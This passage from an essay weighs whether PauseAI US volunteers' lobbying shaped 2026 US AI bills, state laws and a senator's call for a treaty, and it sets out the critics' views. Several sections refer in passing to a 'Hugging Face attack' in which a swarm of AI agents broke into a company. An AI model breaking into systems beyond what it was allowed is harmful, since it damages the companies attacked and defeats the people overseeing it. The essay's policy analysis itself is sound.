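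This is limited evidence that the lobbying had an effect. Warner led the bill, which PYMNTS attributes to warnings from AI executives and anxious voters. Kim already had a reason to work on AI because he sits on the commerce committee. As of June, he had not cosponsored the bill that PauseAI US endorsed. Warner's bill is about managing AI risk and is not a call for a treaty.

Coincidence is also quite likely. Hindustan Times counted dozens of lawmakers promoting AI proposals that September. If 50 of the 535 members were doing so, a random group of five would have a nearly 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Similarly, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, announced a bill on 9 September to help organisations track and control AI agents. A volunteer could assume that his was the unnamed New Jersey office where two volunteers had such a good meeting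 in April. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says that Gottheimer and his Republican partner, Mike Lawler, cited the Hugging Face attack.

It is unclear whether Rob Menendez, Donald Norcross, Veronica Escobar or Booker has spoken about extinction or a treaty since April. Two detailed news reports on the September bill to ban superintelligence don't name any of them as supporters, but neither report lists the cosponsors. The four could also have raised either subject at a town hall or in a newsletter without national coverage.

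### State laws

PauseAI US doesn't claim credit for SB 53 or the RAISE Act on its fundraising pages. This fits the record, since its known part in the California debate was asking people to call about SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

Encode has a much better claim to have influenced SB 53 because it was one of the bill's sponsors, but that claim rests on the work of its paid staff. Its 20 students went to Sacramento about two weeks before the final votes, while Wiener was settling the last amendments with the governor's office. They may have encouraged some legislators who were already in favour. The committee that heard about their visit passed the bill 12 to 1, so the bill needed little extra support there.

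In New York, the parents who wrote to Hochul got part of what they wanted. She signed the RAISE Act but cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90 per cent. Their letter and the supporters' phone calls may have made a veto more awkward for her, but the technology industry seems to have had at least as much influence on the text.

### Why Congress paid attention in the autumn

Before the summer, few members of Congress talked about losing control of AI. By September, the Senate majority leader was telling reporters that Congress could put guardrails on AI without losing the race with China. Volunteers had spent three years asking for something like this.

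Events, beginning with the Hugging Face attack, explain much of the change. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. That month Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then published an essay calling for slower progress, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

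Coxon's warning can't explain all the bills, because several came before it. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September. Common Dreams calls that bill a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

There is more evidence of involvement by paid advocates than by volunteers. Rep. Ted Lieu's office published a statement from Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcoming the Kill Switch Act as "a great step in the right direction" on extinction risk. Lieu introduced the bill a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, with a Republican partner and several endorsements already lined up, so he was probably working on it before the attack became public. His contacts with advocates may have helped, but he also has a computer science degree and had been introducing AI bills for years.

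The same difficulty arises with Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who toured the Center for AI Policy's exhibition in 2025. Foster and Lieu met the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, in early September to discuss a select committee on AI. That meeting is weak evidence that the students' displays influenced Foster, a physicist who followed AI long before the exhibition and probably went because he was interested. Advocates tend to meet the members who were going to act anyway, which makes their meetings look more productive than they are.

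Some of the new attention had little to do with what the volunteers wanted. Solender's examples of cross-party work include a caucus on small businesses that use AI. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins at superintelligence "wins". MeriTalk reports that Hawley, whose Act was the volunteers' fallback request, told a hearing that he wanted to hold companies liable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". He suspected that executives who warned of catastrophe wanted an exemption from competition law and a role in writing the rules.

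### A senator asks for a treaty

The best evidence for PauseAI US's theory of influence is that Senator Sanders now asks for nearly what its volunteers do. At the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September, he said he was doing all he could to get Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an AI treaty. He cited the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). De Simone had cited the same agreement at the Capitol in April.

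Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September. It would set prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also create a federal AI department, which would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements on a ban, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). So volunteers could present the bill as a step towards a treaty, even though its pause would start in the United States.

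Sanders might have reached this position without the volunteers. The Cold War comparison is common, and neither he nor Casar seems to have credited them. Sanders had access to leading researchers and was already worried about what AI billionaires would do to workers. An OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind software engineer publicly backed the bill. If PauseAI US did help, it most likely did so indirectly, through years of interviews and protests that made the word "pause" familiar. The group lists appearances in The New York Times, Bloomberg and Fortune, but a senator's office would have no reason to record which article the idea came from.

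PauseAI US also says that asking for a pause makes milder measures easier to pass. One reaction to the Sanders bill slightly supports this. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach", and his group could now look moderate by comparison. But proposing a ban could also put off legislators who would otherwise have considered testing. As of early October, Congress had passed neither a ban nor a testing measure.

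### How to test the less tangible claims

The best period for testing whether legislators' opinions shifted runs from 14 April, when PauseCon ended, to 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, because later statements have too many other causes. The MIRI employee already had a graphic of politicians from both parties acknowledging AI risk. Someone could date each statement in it, add new ones, and check whether the number rose faster in those three months than in the three before, and whether the new names came from states that had sent volunteers.

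PauseAI US says that most Americans have never heard that frontier AI can be paused. A pollster could track this by asking people every six months whether they have heard it. General questions about AI would not measure the effect of PauseAI US's campaign, because people worry about AI for many reasons. In a recent poll cited by the Los Angeles Times, 53 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. A campaign against data centres would more plausibly explain that rise than a campaign against extinction.

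The growth in local groups, from about 30 to more than 50, is easier to believe. But PauseAI US doesn't publish what counts as a group, so a chapter with one leader and a quiet group chat could count as much as one that meets its representative every quarter. The number of groups that held an event or a meeting in the past three months would be more informative.

PauseAI US trained at least 60 people, and the MIRI employee's account is good evidence that he, at least, went home more willing to lobby again. It would be more useful to know how many of the volunteers have since arranged a meeting themselves, because De Simone arranged the April meetings for them. If they have since met with far more offices than the people who signed up and then cancelled, the training probably helped. This comparison is rough, though, because those who cancelled may have been busier or less keen to begin with.

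### The critics and the organisers' replies

Some people who worry about AI doubt that a popular movement is worth their time, because they think voters have little influence over a technical question in which companies and governments have so much at stake. PauseAI's global organisation replies that a legislator can fully believe a briefing and still do nothing because no voter has asked her to act. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told its organisers in February 2026 that she agreed with them but needed more public support. Blair heard something similar about the member from Pittsburgh, and Bricmont's answer could likewise be a polite refusal.

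Another doubt is whether a movement can grow fast enough. PauseAI Global says it has built organised groups in more than 15 countries in three years on less than $600,000, and that its 300-person London march was the largest AI safety protest so far. These are good results for the money, but 300 marchers are not many for a movement seeking a worldwide treaty. PauseAI Global responds that movements grow in bursts. It argues that a shocking event brings in many new people and briefly makes unlikely laws possible, but only if an organisation is ready to use the opportunity.

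The summer of 2026 was a fair test of that idea. A swarm of AI agents had broken into a company, legislators were frightened, and the House was in Washington for only a week in mid-September. The Future of Life Institute filled an auditorium that week, but nobody is known to have brought volunteers to congressional offices. Organisers could fairly say they had too little staff and money, which is why they were appealing for both. PauseAI Global expected to run out of funds in October. Organisers may also have been busy with phone calls that nobody has tallied yet.

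Critics in the industry and the White House see partisan politics. Cruz and David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for government control "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. PauseAI US trained its volunteers to be polite to offices of both parties, and Republicans such as Hawley and Blackburn had backed tests before the alarm began. But Republicans control both chambers, and Sanders and Casar, who sponsored the bill closest to a pause, lead the progressive wing, so volunteers in states such as Idaho may now have to explain that the idea isn't Sanders's.

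The most practical criticism is that no government will agree to a pause, so volunteers should ask for something achievable. PauseAI Global answers that the belief that a pause is impossible helps make it impossible, and that voters who organise around a pause will support any serious safety law. Others objected to a US pause before China had agreed to one. Casar replied that guardrails now would show that America was serious about a deal.

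If the movement does strengthen milder laws, the effect should appear in places like the AI Risk Evaluation Act's list of cosponsors, but it had not by June. Advocates who asked for less have not won a federal law either. The Center for AI Policy proposed audits instead of a pause and held 406 meetings in Congress, but it closed with none of its bills enacted.
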